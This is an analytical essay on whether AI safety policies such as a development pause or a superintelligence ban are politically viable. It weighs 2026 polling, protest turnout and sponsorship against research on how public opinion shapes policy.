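# Judging whether an AI safety policy is viable from its present public support

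## What is being judged, and what present support can show

AI safety policy covers laws and treaties for reducing the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Some proposals are modest, such as requiring developers to publish their safety plans. Others would stop development of the most advanced AI systems. A pause would do so until stated conditions are met, while a ban on superintelligence would forbid AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas presented a bill to the United States Congress that combines the two. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would ban superintelligence, pause advanced development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence has set safety rules, and require companies to get the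 department's approval before releasing an advanced system to the public.

People deciding whether to draft, fund or campaign for an AI safety policy want to know if it is viable, meaning that a named body has a real chance of adopting it before a named date and that it would last once adopted. They look first at how much support the policy has today, because that is easy to find. It is harder to tell how much today's support reveals about adoption some years later, and much of the useful evidence comes from older fights over nuclear testing, smoking and climate.

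### The dispute over a pause

The argument against the viability of a pause is roughly that few people march for one, few legislators sponsor one, and few voters rank AI first among their concerns, so no legislature will adopt one. This conclusion predates the Sanders–Casar bill. Stephen Clare (2023) stated it in the title of *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, which opens with opponents of new housing, who seldom campaign as such and talk about affordable homes and bird habitat instead. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* concludes more bluntly that the pause coalition's political strategy "cannot possibly work". When Sanders and Casar presented their bill, the Associated Press report in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) gave it "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much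 milder rules.

Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, gives the most developed version of this argument in *Press Play To Continue*, an essay about an earlier bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a moratorium on building data centres. He is concerned as much with who supports a pause as with how many people do. Its support comes from the left of the Democratic Party and the right of the Republican Party. Ideas that Sanders has previously shared with the Republican senator Josh Hawley, such as a cap on credit card interest, have mostly made no progress. Leicht thinks such a coalition is unlikely to reach the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate on most bills. He expects moderates to find it useful to denounce the pause, since they lose nothing by doing so and can show that their own AI proposals are not anti-growth. He notes that Democratic moderates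 were calling the moratorium "idiocy" within hours.

The reply *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* objects that all this treats the political climate as fixed when it is changing quickly. It cites research by the polling firm Blue Rose that AI is gaining salience faster than any other issue. Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act, not which side they take. The reply adds that Leicht leaves out the possibility that policymakers will become worried themselves. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, argues from history in *The Feasibility of a Pause*, which lists international agreements that restricted technologies, including the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the Biological Weapons Convention. PauseAI predicts that mass unemployment or AI incidents could lead people to support a pause "either progressively or suddenly", and warns against judging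 the campaign's chances by short-term results.

The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Leicht allows that a broad anti-AI coalition could form after an upheaval, though he thinks it is unlikely to come together fully. In the comments on the reply, he agreed that an anti-AI movement will grow whatever safety advocates do, but he doubts that people worried about human extinction would control what it puts into law. Both sides accept that public support can change, but they disagree about whether it will spread to centrists in Congress and which version of a pause it will back.

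### What the three measures record

"Support" in this argument slides between three measures: poll results, protest turnout, and legislative sponsors and votes.

A poll result is the share of a sample that picked one answer to a question someone else wrote. Answering requires almost nothing of respondents. The result shows which side people take when asked, but it shows how important the issue is to them only if the pollster asks about that separately. The same survey can therefore find that most voters favour a policy and that few rank it first.

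Turnout is a better sign of strong feeling because attending an event takes up part of a day. But it also depends on how well the event was organised, so a small crowd may mean indifference or just a new organisation with a short mailing list.

Sponsorships and votes show how many officeholders will publicly back a particular bill. They are the measure closest to the decision, but an imperfect guide to what legislators think. Some legislators agree with a bill but don't back it because of donors or party leaders. Others back a bill they expect to fail, and Leicht half-suspects this of politicians who want to brand themselves as thought leaders on AI.

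For AI, different measures of public support give different results. PauseAI cites polls in which almost 70% of the public favours a pause. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that about two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's San Francisco office on 20 October 2026, as part of a walkout across 50 cities and campuses. The September bill had two lead sponsors, both prominent progressives. A sceptic who cites the crowd and an advocate who cites the polls may both have their facts right, so a claim that support is low needs to specify which measure it relies on.

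Some politically relevant facts don't show up in any of the three. Fortune reported that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill by name. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares the sponsors' concern, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary. Support from industry insiders could help the bill more than another thousand marchers would, and allies declining to sign on could hurt it by more than those marchers would help.

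### Passing now, passing later, and lasting

People also mean different things when they call a policy viable, and much of the quarrel comes from switching between them.

In the narrowest sense, a policy is viable if it could pass now, with the present legislators and president. The Sanders–Casar bill very probably could not. Roll Call reported that, in the week of the bill's release, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and described superintelligence as a race that the United States was winning. Present support is good evidence of whether a policy could pass now, and this is the sense of viability that advocates of a pause have least reason to dispute.

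A policy might instead be able to pass after a plausible trigger event, meaning an accident, disclosure or crisis that suddenly draws attention to a problem. Such an event can open a policy window, a short period in which the problem has attention, a proposal is ready and the politics are favourable. The chance of adoption by this route is the chance that a trigger event happens before the deadline multiplied by the chance that the proposal passes if one does. Today's polls and sponsor lists don't show how likely a trigger event is. They are weak evidence of whether the proposal would pass after one, since a proposal with a drafted text and some supporters in the legislature has a better chance than one without.

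Viability also depends on whether the policy would last and whether anyone could enforce it. If the only test were whether a pause could pass, a moratorium passed in a panic and repealed eighteen months later would count as viable. Leicht's main objection to a pause concerns durability and enforcement. He thinks the version most likely to pass in a hurry is a purely American one, with the treaty left for later. He expects that computing power, money and talent would then regroup abroad, and that a single country that stayed out could become the industry's new home. In his account, an enforceable treaty is both essential to a pause and its "least politically feasible element". PauseAI disagrees about the treaty. It argues that a ban in the United States alone, or even in California alone, would halt cutting-edge development because China and the rest of the world are far behind. That estimate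 goes out of date quickly, since it depends on the size of the lead when the ban takes effect. But PauseAI shares the worry about durability, and insists that governments must not lift a pause before it is safe to continue.

### Feasible for whom

Political philosophers' work on what "politically feasible" means clears up part of this dispute. *Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) treats feasibility as a relation between agents, the actions they pursue, the outcomes they are after and the historical setting. It proposes two tests, both of which *Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin, 2017) quotes in full. The categorical test rules out an outcome if it conflicts with a hard constraint, such as logic or a law of nature. The comparative test ranks outcomes by how likely an agent is to bring them about, given soft constraints and *given that the agent tries*. Soft constraints (the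 economic system, institutions, culture, other people's motives) make an outcome less likely but not impossible.

Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, writes the two ideas as formulas. Let O be an outcome and A an action that some agent, a person or an organised group, could take within the relevant period. In the yes-or-no sense, O is feasible if there is any A for which

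P(O | A) > 0,

that is, if some available action gives the outcome a chance above zero. The degree of feasibility is

SF(O) = P(O | max A),

the probability of the outcome given the best action available. In both senses Lawford-Smith counts an outcome as brought about only if it would be more or less stable, which is the demand that a policy last. She thinks the yes-or-no version does little work in politics because it excludes so little, and a pause illustrates the point. Leicht himself grants that a government could enact one: frontier AI depends on a long supply chain ending in huge data centres, and shutting that down would be costly but possible. The useful question is one of degree.

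Lawford-Smith assesses feasibility "given that the agent tries", so an agent's own reluctance does not make an outcome less feasible for that agent, but other people's reluctance does. In her example, it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to lift the restrictions on leaving North Korea, since he need only decide to. It is not very feasible for Australia to take in North Korean immigrants, because that depends on Kim. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, applies the same reasoning to American health care. A reform becomes law if majorities in both chambers approve the same text and the president signs it. A senator who wants the reform has only to vote for it, while a campaigner must first change the minds of voters and politicians.

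PauseAI's "not impossible" and Leicht's line about 60 senators are thus about different agents. A domestic pause is very feasible for Congress and the president acting together. It is much less feasible for a campaign group, because the senators' present unwillingness is a soft constraint on anything the group does. Polls, turnout and sponsor counts measure that constraint as it stands today. Soft constraints can also weaken over time, and both philosophers distinguish what an agent can do now from what it could become able to do. For example, someone who speaks no Portuguese cannot hold a conversation in it today but can take a class to learn it.

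The idea of "trying" has critics. Hamlin says it needs much more work. The philosopher David Wiens, as Silva summarises him, treats motivation as a finite resource like money, technology and institutions, so effort spent on one reform is not available for the next. Silva's answer is to assess a single proposal for a single agent first, and then weigh it against other uses of the same effort. That seems the right order for someone choosing what to work on, and it suggests a workable rule, which is to assume that the campaign happens but not that legislators want what it asks for. Assuming that the campaign happens addresses PauseAI's fair concern that pessimism about a pause can be self-fulfilling, since poor odds are no argument against trying if they look poor only because nobody is expected to try. Legislators' willingness should not be assumed, because viability depends on what the adopting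 body is likely to do, which Lawford-Smith explicitly distinguishes from what is feasible.

### The proposal, the body and the date

Lawford-Smith gives another example, a vineyard whose grapes must be picked before they spoil. Whether the harvest is feasible depends on who is available and how long the grapes will keep. An idle fruit-pickers' union could do it, but one person working alone could not. The question "Is a pause viable?" likewise has no answer until one specifies which pause is meant. PauseAI's California ban, the data centre moratorium, the Sanders–Casar bill and a global treaty would all count as some kind of pause, but they need the consent of very different people.

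The table compares three kinds of AI law by the votes they need. A transparency law requires developers to publish safety information, while under a licensing law they must get permission before building or releasing a system. California represents the states, and the counts assume that every seat is filled and every member votes.

| Proposal | Votes in the legislature | Who else must agree |
|---|---|---|
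| State transparency law (California) | 41 of 80 in the Assembly, 21 of 40 in the Senate | The governor |
| Federal licensing law | 218 of 435 in the House, 60 of 100 in the Senate to end debate | The president |
| Treaty | 67 of 100 in the Senate, none in the House | The president, and every other government whose membership the treaty needs |

If the president vetoes the federal law, overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators. Leicht doubts that this would come up, because he finds it hard to picture a movement that has persuaded 60 senators but not the president. The treaty is hard to achieve even with the president's support. Neither party has held 67 Senate seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs votes from both, and it also needs China's agreement. A president can sometimes avoid the two-thirds vote by putting an international agreement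 through Congress as an ordinary law, which also requires the House's approval. It would be odd to draw the same conclusion about all three rows from a national poll showing 70% in favour.

The deadline changes the answer just as much. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the Sanders–Casar bill has until 3 January 2027, and almost nobody would expect it to pass by then. A deadline of December 2030 would allow time for two new Congresses and a new president. People can usefully disagree about a claim like "The United States Congress enacts a licensing law for advanced AI by the end of 2030, and the law is still in force three years later." The claim "A pause is politically impossible" is too vague for that until its author specifies who would enact the pause, by when, and how long it would have to last.

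### What a low reading does to the odds

If the proposal, body and date are settled and measured support is low, how far the estimate should fall depends on the base rate and the likelihood ratio. The base rate is the share of comparable proposals that were eventually adopted. The likelihood ratio is how often a given level of support occurs among proposals that later succeed, divided by how often it occurs among those that do not. A ratio of 1 means that the level of support should not change the estimate, and the further the ratio is from 1, the more the estimate should move.

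Here is an invented example of 100 comparable proposals, sorted by their early support and by what became of them.

| | Low support early on | High support early on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Not adopted | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

Of the 100 proposals, 5 succeeded, so the base rate is 5%. Of the 94 that began with low support, 4 succeeded (about 4.3%), and of the 6 that began with high support, 1 did (about 17%). Learning that a proposal has low support therefore barely changes its estimated chance of success, while learning that it has high support more than triples that estimate.

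The likelihood ratios give the same answer. Low support occurs in 4 of 5 successes (80%) and 90 of 95 failures (about 95%), so its ratio is 0.80 / 0.95, or roughly 0.84. Multiplying the starting odds of 5 to 95 by 0.84 gives new odds of about 4 to 90, which is the same 4.3% chance of success. High support occurs in 20% of successes and about 5% of failures, so its ratio is 3.8.

In this invented world, sceptics of a pause are right that proposals with low support nearly always fail (90 of 94 do), and advocates are right that most adopted policies once looked hopeless (4 of 5 did). Neither fact shows that low support is informative. The sceptics have good reason for pessimism, but the 5% adoption rate across all proposals justifies nearly all of it before anyone counts marchers. The advocates' list of past victories leaves out the 90 proposals that looked just as hopeless and failed.

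Arguments in this debate often rely on an unstated base rate. Leicht's remark about the ideas Sanders and Hawley have shared appeals to a class of comparable proposals and names a couple of failures. PauseAI's list of treaties appeals to another class but includes only successes, so it proves that such agreements are possible without showing what share of attempts succeeded. The choice of class can matter more than the reading of support, since raising the base rate from 5% to 10% shifts the estimate far more than the low reading did.

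Low support would be stronger evidence against a proposal if it were uncommon among proposals that eventually succeed. Nearly every failure begins with low support, so the denominator of the ratio is close to 1 and the result depends almost entirely on the numerator, the share of successes that began with low support. If only 2 of the 5 successes had begun that way, low support would cut a proposal's chance of success to about 2.2%. If only 1 had, the chance would fall to about 1.1%, and giving up on the proposal would start to look reasonable.

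Present support is more likely to be a good guide to viability under some conditions, most clearly when the deadline is short, since a law that passes next year usually has sponsors this year. It also helps if the measure of support covers the people who will decide, and if opinion on the issue moves slowly. Additional low readings add less evidence than they seem to. Small crowds and short sponsor lists may both result from low salience, and multiplying their likelihood ratios as if they were independent would then count the same fact twice.

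The real numbers still have to come from back-tests, which take measures of support from a past date and compare the outcome predicted from them with what happened. A back-test limited to famous victories would fill in only the top row of the table.

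## Reading the polls

AI policy does better in polls than on the other two measures of support. In the autumn of 2026, most Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast, and larger majorities wanted AI companies to meet safety standards. Anyone who says support is low must therefore mean something narrower, such as support for a pause in particular, or the number of voters who care much about the issue. Advocates who cite the majorities face a different problem, because majorities often don't get the policies they want.

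### What a poll question leaves out

Many respondents have thought little about AI policy before a pollster contacts them. When Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked adults in March how much they knew about AI, 34% answered "just some" and 19% "hardly anything". Such respondents rely heavily on the question's wording and the answer options.

Two polls on the pace of AI show how the available answers affect the results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* gives results from February 2026: 63% said too quickly, 19% about the right pace and 2% too slowly, while 16% were not sure. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September poll by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, in which almost the same share, 64%, chose "too fast". Almost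 everyone else in that poll also gave a view, with 27% saying "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The comparison isn't clean because the polls were seven months apart, but some of the people who chose "about right" would probably have chosen "not sure" if they could.

Even the share of people who say AI is moving "too fast" varies by pollster. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives 71% from an Economist/YouGov poll in May, whereas Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reports a September poll in which only half of voters thought so. A five-point difference between two polls on AI therefore means little.

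Some polls give respondents information before asking their opinion. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute (2026), which advocates AI regulation, asked voters about government testing of advanced models. It first told them that the tests would look for help with cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. The answers show what people think just after hearing that list. Voters in a real campaign would hear it too, but they would also hear lengthy, funded campaigning from opponents.

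Most questions also leave out trade-offs, so respondents can favour safety, innovation and low prices without choosing between them. Many don't measure how strongly respondents feel. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey on new data centres did, and found that 49% of Americans opposed building them in their area and 31% strongly opposed it. A legislator deciding how to vote on data centres would learn more from the second figure.

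### How often majorities get what they want

Political scientists have tested the link between opinion and policy by matching old survey questions with what government did next. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, Page and Shapiro (1983) collected 357 cases from 1935 to 1979 in which American opinion had moved significantly, usually by at least six points or so, and checked which way policy had moved by about a year later. Policy moved with opinion in 43% of cases, against it in 22%, and not at all in 33%. They could not classify the rest. When policy did move, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time. The match was closer for large changes in opinion and for salient issues.

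Monroe (1998) compared majority preferences with policy outcomes on more than 500 issues in *Public Opinion and Public Policy, 1980–1993*. Policy agreed with the majority 55% of the time, down from 63% in Monroe's earlier study of 1960 to 1979. Majorities were more likely to get their way when they preferred existing policy (about 70% of cases) than when they wanted a change (about 45%).

Those percentages are enough to work out a likelihood ratio for majority support. They imply that the majority wanted change on about 60 of every 100 issues, which gives the following table.

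| | Majority wanted the change | Majority preferred existing policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change adopted | 27 | 12 | 39 |
| Change not adopted | 33 | 28 | 61 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

A majority supported 27 of the 39 changes that were adopted (69%) and 33 of the 61 that failed (54%), so the likelihood ratio is about 1.28 for having a majority and about 0.67 for lacking one. For a proposal with a 5% base rate, a majority in the polls raises the chance of adoption to about 6.3%, and the lack of one lowers it to about 3.4%. The difference is small, and nearly a third of the adopted changes had no majority behind them.

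Policy proposals with larger majorities in favour are more likely to be adopted, though the difference is perhaps smaller than one would expect. Gilens (2012), in *Affluence and Influence*, assembled nearly 2,000 survey questions about proposed federal policies, mainly from 1981 to 2002, and recorded whether the government adopted each proposal within four years. Gilens and Page (2014) used 1,779 of these cases in *Testing Theories of American Politics*. Changes with a narrow majority in favour passed about 30% of the time, and those with 80% in favour about 43%.

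Gilens and Page's better-known finding is that, after they allowed for the preferences of affluent Americans and organised interest groups, the preferences of people on middle incomes had almost no effect of their own on policy. Bashir (2015) replied in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* that their statistical test tends to underestimate the influence of the middle by a wide margin. Enns (2015) objected in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that the two income groups can support policies at different levels but still rank them in the same order. If 80% of the affluent and 60% of the middle favour one policy, while 50% and 30% favour another, a government that listened only to the affluent would adopt the first policy before the second, which is also the order the middle would choose. Enns found that even where the groups' levels of support differ, policy ends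 up about where it would if officials had followed the middle.

This dispute matters a great deal for democratic theory but less for forecasting. If affluent and middle-income people mostly want the same things, a poll of everyone helps predict whether a policy will be adopted, whichever group legislators listen to. The dispute becomes a problem for forecasting on issues where the two groups disagree.

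State governments also often depart from public opinion. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) used national surveys to estimate support in each state for 39 policies, including measures on abortion, health care and education. State policy matched the majority's view only about half the time, though it matched more often on salient issues. More popular policies were still considerably more likely to be in force.

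Burstein's *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003) covers 30 studies and concludes that opinion had an effect in about three-quarters of the relationships they tested, more so when the issue was salient. Burstein later became more doubtful. *Why Estimates of the Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy Are Too High* (2006) points out that researchers can only study issues that pollsters have asked about, and those tend to be the prominent ones. There are no polls on many proposals before Congress.

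That objection also applies to the table above. An adoption rate of 39% is far too high for an ordinary bill, because Congress enacts only a few percent of bills. The likelihood ratio may still apply to AI, but it should be combined with a lower base rate.

### Background checks for gun sales

American gun policy shows how a very large public majority can fail to produce a law. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The following April, Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, proposed an amendment to require background checks on buyers at gun shows and online. An ABC News–Washington Post poll that month found 86% support for checks on such sales. On 17 April the Senate voted 54 to 46 for the amendment, short of the 60 votes it needed to pass. The majority leader, Harry Reid, supported it and voted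 no only to keep the right to bring it back.

The proposal had overwhelming support in the polls, a recent trigger event, sponsors from both parties and a majority of senators. The 60-vote rule explains part of the defeat, but the 86% support was also softer than it looked. When Gallup asked about the Senate vote itself later in April, 65% said the Senate should have passed the measure and 29% agreed with its defeat. Some people who liked the idea of background checks evidently did not want this bill, or did not mind seeing it fail.

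In November 2016, voters in Maine and Nevada decided directly, rather than through legislators, whether to extend background checks to most private gun sales. The measure lost in Maine with 48% in favour and won in Nevada with just over 50%, by fewer than 10,000 votes out of 1.1 million. Both states have many gun owners, so their results would differ somewhat from a national poll, and voters in Washington State had passed a similar measure in 2014 with 59%. But geography alone doesn't explain a gap of more than 35 points from the national figure. Voters also had a detailed text in front of them and had been through a campaign in which opponents described burdens that the pollsters' short questions had left out.

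Opponents of gun control also felt more strongly about it than supporters did. They were a minority, but many of them gave money, wrote to their representatives and voted on this issue alone, while most of the 86% did not. A senator from a rural state could reasonably expect to lose more votes by supporting the amendment than by opposing it.

Nevada's measure passed narrowly, but it was not viable for its first three years. The state's attorney general declared it unenforceable because it relied on the FBI to run checks that the FBI declined to run, and the state had no working version until legislators rewrote the law in 2019.

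AI rules do not yet face a bloc of opponents comparable to gun-rights voters. Few Americans want less regulation of AI, and fewer still think AI is developing too slowly. But most of the support for AI proposals may be as casual as support for background checks turned out to be, and a well-funded campaign could find the drawbacks that voters care about.

### The AI polls side by side

The AI polls of 2026 differ mostly in how strict a policy respondents considered. At the mild end, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a choice between more and less regulation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers safety standards and a choice among four paces of development.

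The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy organisation that has called for a pause since 2023, surveyed adults about one in the autumn of 2025. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports voter support for the September bill. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a pre-election survey on superintelligence by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, which defined the term for respondents as AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything".

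| Subject of the question | Sample and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More or less regulation (Navigator Research) | Americans, October 2026 | 66% more, 12% less |
| Requiring independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Adults, published 30 September 2026 | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Pace of AI development (AP-NORC, in Labow) | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September 2026 | 64% too fast |
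| What AI companies should do, with four options (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Adults, published 30 September 2026 | 47% slow down, 30% stop until safety can be evaluated |
| Immediate pause "until safety is proven" (Future of Life Institute) | 2,000 adults, September–October 2025 | Just under two-thirds support |
| Sanders–Casar bill (Common Dreams) | Voters, published 10 September 2026 | 68% support |
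| Companies building superintelligent AI (Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos) | 1,000 registered voters, late September 2026 | 58% oppose |

Surprisingly, support doesn't fall steadily from the top of the table to the bottom. A requirement for independent standards has 20 points more support than "more regulation", even though it is a form of regulation. People apparently prefer a specific safeguard to government activity in general. The Sanders–Casar bill, which contains both a pause and a ban, has slightly more support than the pause alone. Few respondents can have known the bill well within days of its release, so most of the 68% were presumably reacting to a description.

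The format of the question shifts support for a pause by much more than these small gaps. When asked about a pause by itself, close to two-thirds of adults support it. In the Quinnipiac poll, where respondents could choose to slow development down instead, only 30% wanted companies to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise reports from its own September poll that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

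The two results are compatible. Someone whose first choice is to slow down may still prefer a pause to carrying on as before, and will say yes to a pollster who mentions nothing milder. If the Quinnipiac figures are roughly right, more than half of the people who support a pause in a yes-or-no question would rather have something less drastic. (The polls are a year apart and the wording differs, so this is only a rough estimate.)

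A final vote on a single bill resembles the yes-or-no question, but most of the struggle over legislation comes earlier, when members of Congress choose which bill to advance. On these numbers, the moderates whom Leicht expects to denounce a pause would be in a comfortable position, because a moderate who backs mandatory standards is closer to the typical voter's first choice than a sponsor of the pause is. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that when voters had to choose between policies for advanced AI, mandatory safety and security standards won every comparison that included them. The institute wants such standards, which is a reason for some caution, but the result fits what the other pollsters found.

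A ban on superintelligence is harder to judge. The 58% of voters in the Bryson Gillette survey who opposed companies building it may not support a law against it, especially one with penalties and inspections. But 61% of voters in the survey believed that humans would keep little or no control over such a system, which gives them a clear reason to want a ban if someone can explain how it would work.

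Voters are also unsure who should run the regulatory system they support. In the Navigator survey, 48% put independent experts from outside government and industry among the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, and only 33% chose a new federal agency. The Sanders–Casar bill would rely on a new federal department. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Opponents of a licensing law could easily use this distrust to argue against it, and the argument would work even on people who think AI is dangerous.

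### Support when there is a price

Several pollsters have mentioned a possible downside of caution in their questions. When Rutgers University researchers set risk against innovation, 59% wanted strict regulation and 25% wanted minimal regulation, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* describes a 2025 Axios Harris poll in which 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress. A Fox News poll included the usual argument against a pause, that China would pull ahead. In that poll, 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China" (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

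These results suggest that people still favor caution when a rival is mentioned. But "careful" is an easy word to agree with, and the downside of caution was abstract in each case. Respondents did not have to accept a smaller pension or the loss of a tool they use at work.

The best attempt to force a choice is an experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries, including about 2,000 in the United States. Respondents saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and picked one from each pair, so they sometimes had to give up one thing they wanted in order to get another. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This let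 the researchers measure how much each feature affected the choice.

A proposal that put safety first was 12 percentage points more likely to win than one that put innovation first, or roughly 56% against 44%. The other two features had about a quarter of that effect. The preference for safety was clear in six countries, including the United States, while in China it pointed the same way but wasn't statistically significant. The 56% is well below 8 in 10, though the figures aren't directly comparable, partly because in some pairs both proposals had the same aim. Even so, the experiment shows that the public leans towards safety but will trade some of it away.

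American respondents showed no clear preference for international over national rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Neither public is demanding a treaty, though neither would necessarily resist one. Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others did, though both groups preferred safety. If Gilens and Page are right about whose preferences influence policy, a poll of all adults somewhat overstates the political support for strict safety rules.

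Democrats and Republicans differ less on AI than on most American political issues. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, and Navigator found that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans favored more regulation. AI proposals therefore have better prospects than the party make-up of their sponsors suggests, because reaching 60 Senate votes will almost certainly require Republicans. This agreement between the parties may be fragile, though. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, so many voters have not yet heard a party position they feel bound to share.

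### Where AI ranks

A poll question about candidates that mentions only AI can make AI look like a decisive issue, but it can't show how much AI matters to voters compared with their other concerns. For example, a memo by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) cites a finding that 76% of voters prefer a candidate who supports regulating AI because its risks are so large.

Navigator used a better method for that purpose. It asked Americans to pick the five issues the president and Congress should focus on, and repeated the question through the year.

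| Issue | Share placing it in their top five |
|---|---|
| AI, December 2025 | 7% |
| AI, August 2026 | 11% |
| AI, September 2026 | 16% |
| AI, October 2026 | 21% |
| Healthcare, October 2026 | 41% |
| Jobs and the economy, October 2026 | 44% |
| Inflation and the cost of living, October 2026 | 61% |

The share of voters naming AI among their top issues tripled in ten months, the largest rise of any issue Navigator tested. This put AI level with crime and taxes, though still far behind the cost of living. The measure is also lenient, since a voter could name AI fifth and not consider it when voting. The sceptics are therefore very probably right that few voters rank AI first, but by October the same could be said of crime.

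Salience has changed much more than opinion about which side to take. Pew Research Center (2026) asks how people feel about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life". In June 2025, 50% were more concerned than excited, and a year later 52% were. Page and Shapiro would not have counted a change that small, though they might just have counted the six-point rise in demand for more regulation in Navigator's surveys between December 2025 and October 2026. An August 2023 poll in Public Citizen's memo found that 72% of voters favoured slowing AI down. Majorities have favoured caution for at least three years, and for most of that time politicians could safely ignore them.

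Feelings may be getting stronger among people who were already worried. The Rutgers researchers found that the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of adults in a March poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. By September the figure had levelled off at 53%.

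If voters come to care more about AI, they will not necessarily care more about a pause. A voter who moves AI into their top five issues because of job losses may be just as happy with a retraining programme as with a pause. In Navigator's October survey, 44% put safety and security (a category that runs from scams to AI threatening humanity) among their top two concerns about AI, while 35% chose the economy and 35% chose effects on society such as fake content. Quinnipiac found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but when it asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

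Most Americans therefore support stricter AI rules and slower development, and most also support a pause when the question is yes or no. Support is low in the sense that only about three in ten wanted a pause as their first choice in September, and that AI ranks low as a priority, though it rises each month. The majorities justify raising the estimate of a policy's chances only slightly, by as much as Monroe's figures suggest or a little less, because public opinion influences policy least when salience is low. AI's low ranking is the stronger evidence against a pause passing soon, but it counts for less with a 2030 deadline because it has changed more than the other poll results in the past year.

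## Reading protest turnout

Polls show that most Americans favour stricter rules for AI, but not how many would give up their time to campaign for them. Protest turnout gives a rough idea, and for AI safety it has been low. The biggest march so far, in London in November 2026, drew about 1,000 people. Research on protest suggests that a large crowd can help a cause, but it doesn't follow that a small crowd dooms one. Sceptics of a pause nevertheless read low turnout as a sign that the policy has no future.

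### What politicians learn from a crowd

Susanne Lohmann's *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993) explains why politicians might pay attention to protesters even though protesters are rarely typical voters. In the model, citizens know from their own lives how well a policy works, but the leader who could change it does not. Protesting is a burden for each citizen. People with extreme views want the policy changed however it has treated them, so they protest in any case. People with moderate views protest only if they have fared badly enough to make the burden worthwhile. The leader therefore estimates how many extremists would have come anyway, subtracts them from the turnout, and changes the policy if enough moderates remain.

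Suppose a minister expects 300 committed activists at any march about AI (the figure is invented). If 320 people come, the minister learns almost nothing. If 1,000 come, the minister learns that about 700 people who don't normally protest about AI have turned out. A minister who had expected 1,000 activists would learn nothing from the same crowd. Joining a campaign online takes only a minute, so the minister would learn much less about moderates from 1,000 new sign-ups than from 1,000 people at a march. Lohmann later applied the same reasoning to the Leipzig demonstrations of 1989.

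Politicians can observe more about a protest than its size. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that protesters try to display four qualities: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Wouters and Walgrave (2017) tested all four in *Demonstrating Power*. They produced television news items about a demonstration, varied the four qualities at random, and showed the items to Belgian national and regional politicians. Numbers and unity had the most effect. Politicians who saw a large crowd, or one whose members agreed with each other, considered the issue more important, moved closer to the protesters' position and were more willing to act on it. Their prior views also had a large effect, but Wouters and Walgrave found no sign that the crowd had less effect on unsympathetic politicians than on sympathetic ones.

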